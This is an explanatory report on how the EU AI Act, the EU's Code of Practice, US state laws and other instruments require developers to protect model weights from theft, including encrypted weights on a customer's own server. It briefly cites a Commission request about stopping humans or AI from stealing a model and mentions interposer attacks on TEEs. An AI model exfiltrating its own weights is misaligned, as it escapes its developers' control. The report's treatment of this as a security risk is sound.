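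### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model".

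The article does not define "adequate" or mention theft. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions model theft and suggests securing weights and servers, including with physical access controls. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

The duty applies whether the provider supplies the model alone or embedded in a system or product, according to *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, so delivering the model to a customer doesn't seem to end it. It is less clear whether the duty covers the server. The server is arguably part of the model's physical infrastructure, because the model runs on it, but the developer cannot post guards in somebody else's building. The most sensible reading is that the developer must protect the model wherever it is, and should not send it to a machine it cannot adequately secure.

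### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also use other methods. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists model theft as a risk and requires signatories to protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. This commitment therefore still applies after a provider delivers an encrypted copy to one customer.

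The Code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. A proprietary model can therefore lose the Code's protection while it is still worth stealing, because a more capable open-weight model comes out. The factory camera's small model would almost certainly never have qualified for it.

Signatories must say which attackers their security should stop. The list must include "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That budget would easily pay for a $1,000 interposer, but the definition assumes attackers with no existing access to the target organisation, and the customer already has the server. The customer isn't an obvious insider either, since the Code's examples of insiders are mostly the developer's staff and people who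 have infiltrated the developer. The customer fits best under "other expected threat actors", and a developer that sells on-premises licences should expect this threat.

The Code then lists six measures for protecting weights. Several assume that the developer runs the site.

| What the Code asks for | On the customer's server |
|---|---|
| A register of every device and location that stores the weights | The developer can list the server, but not copies of the encrypted file that the customer makes |
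| Access controls, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | The customer administers the disk and can copy the file without an alert |
| Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module | The developer encrypts the file, but may have to justify keeping the key at a broker |
| Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain data | The confidential virtual machine does this |
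| Confidential computing "as appropriate", in attested TEEs | The server has a TEE, but interposer attacks can defeat it |
| Site access for required staff only, with inspections for unauthorised people or devices | The customer decides who and what is authorised |

Each measure has a stated objective, and a signatory may replace the measure if it meets the objective another way. A developer can also follow a measure and still miss its objective. After TEE.fail, for example, a developer would struggle to argue that an attested TEE alone prevents unauthorised access to weights in use.

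Signatories mostly check their own security. The Code calls for outside security reviews if a signatory's expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its expertise adequate may not need one. Signatories must still describe their security in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A signatory to the Code has five days to report after becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, this one appears to apply even when the thief owns the hardware, although the deadline starts only once the developer discovers the theft.

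### How SL3 dropped out of the Code

In early 2025 the Code was moving towards a fixed security benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample policy for developers called the *Safety and Security Framework*. An older version, which METR later said followed the Code's third draft of March 2025, called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and industrial spies. After the final Code appeared, METR rewrote the passage to require protection against "threat actors", without mentioning SL3.

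The final Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office how far their security aligns with relevant standards or guidance. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of such guidance and does not require signatories to reach any of RAND's levels.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the Code's definition of non-state attackers closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop. But the Code did give up a common standard for judging developers' defences. Under the draft, the AI Office could have compared those defences with RAND's published list for SL3, whereas now it has to judge whether the measures each company selects meet that company's own goal.

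### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission sent AI developers its first requests for information in late August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests asked about cybersecurity, the protection of physical infrastructure and, above all, how developers stop humans or AI from stealing the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they were sent on 29 August, three days after Euractiv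 reported on them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives a more plausible date of 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq.

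The requests are evidence that the Commission regards theft of weights as covered by Article 55, but answering one does not mean that a developer has passed an audit or that the Commission has approved its security. It is unclear from Virkkunen's account whether the questions extend to copies on customers' machines. A developer with such copies would be wise to include them in its reply, since incomplete information can itself lead to a fine.

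### California's SB 53

California's law applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures, in Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement addresses theft of weights more directly than Article 55 does.

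SB 53 requires a company to describe its security practices in a framework, follow them and review the framework at least once a year, but it sets no minimum level of security. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a company may redact the published version to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. Redaction is reasonable because a full description would help a thief, but it may leave outsiders unable to tell whether the framework covers customers' servers at all.

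SB 53 requires a company's published framework to explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against them, but it does not require an independent audit. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

Companies also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the customer in the running example copied the weights to avoid paying for a licence, the theft alone would not meet that definition, but it would be a reportable breach under the EU's Code.

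### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the bill after the legislature passed it, so descriptions from 2025 can be out of date. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the earlier version, which required companies to have cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. That version also listed theft of model weights among the incidents that could require a report.

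The amended Act is much closer to SB 53 and centres on published frameworks. New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and places oversight in an office within its financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the developer largely decides what to include in its framework about a server in a customer's building.

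Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, in which independent auditors will compare what a developer does with what it has promised. The value of these audits for on-premises weights will depend on their scope. The developer could ask the auditor to examine a sample of customer installations, but its licence agreements would have to let it admit the auditor to those sites.

### Whether an encrypted model is "unreleased"

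SB 53's duty and the Code's six measures both concern *unreleased* weights. Neither text defines "unreleased", and it is unclear whether the word covers the running example. The developer has given a file to another company, which sounds like a release, but the customer cannot read the file and is not supposed to be able to.

A developer seeking a lighter duty could argue that it has released the weights to this customer, since they have permanently left the developer's premises. SB 53 somewhat supports this argument. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and an on-premises licence makes the model available for use.

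The wording, however, suggests that delivering encrypted weights to a customer does not release them. The legislature had defined "deploy" and chose a different word for the weights. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet has deployed the model but kept its weights, so a deployed model can have unreleased weights. Encrypted delivery is similar, because the customer can use the model but cannot read its weights. Treating delivery as release would also have a perverse result, since the copies that are easiest to steal would be unprotected.

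The case is even stronger in the EU, where "unreleased" most likely means "not yet public". The Code's general commitment lasts until the weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted, and signatories have agreed to interpret the text in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

The better reading of both texts is that encrypted weights on a customer's server are unreleased. This would be less certain if the developer gave the customer the decryption key, because the customer could then read the weights even though the public could not. A developer can avoid the dispute by stating in its framework that its security measures cover customers' copies. In California, it would then risk a penalty if it failed to apply those measures.

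### The US defence framework

Government contracts can require more than general law does. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the defence department to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires. The framework must address theft of AI systems, insider threats, tampering and supply chain risks, and the Act counts a model's trained parameters as part of the system. The framework covers contractors that store or host AI as well as those that develop it, so it could apply to a defence contractor that runs another company's model in its own machine room.

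That may make it the most relevant of these instruments to the running example, because it could bind the customer too. But the Act is an instruction to the department, not a security standard. It called for a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026. The requirements apply to a company only when the department puts them into its procurement rules and contracts. A supplier's claim to be "compliant with Section 1513" therefore means little unless the supplier can identify a contract clause and who checked its compliance.

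The Act directs the department to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors assess themselves or hire an accredited assessor, depending on the sensitivity of the work. CMMC protects certain government information on contractors' systems, and a developer's proprietary weights do not count as such information merely because they are valuable. Like FedRAMP, CMMC is therefore a poor substitute for a requirement written for weights.

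### Conditions on exported chips

Export law can set physical security conditions for servers abroad. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let approved companies install large numbers of advanced chips in other countries if they met security conditions, including physical ones. It also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so its conditions are a poor basis for claims about a server's security.

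The department can still attach conditions to individual export licences. In November 2025, it approved sales of advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. A licence holder that breaks such conditions can face penalties or lose the licence.

Export controls are mainly meant to stop chips from reaching forbidden users, so a customer could obey every rule against reselling its GPUs and still attack its own server. The developer should ask to see the licence conditions, because they may or may not require anyone to inspect the machine room.

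### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls at each company, an external auditor to examine those controls, and a board committee. This auditing is closer to an audit of an operator's procedures than to a laboratory test that attacks a chip.

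The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor would face no fine under the accord, but it would risk embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. The accord could still help a model owner if a signatory included its on-premises deployments among the controls and published the auditor's findings. NVIDIA's participation could matter most, because the running example relies on the company to guard its GPUs' signing keys.
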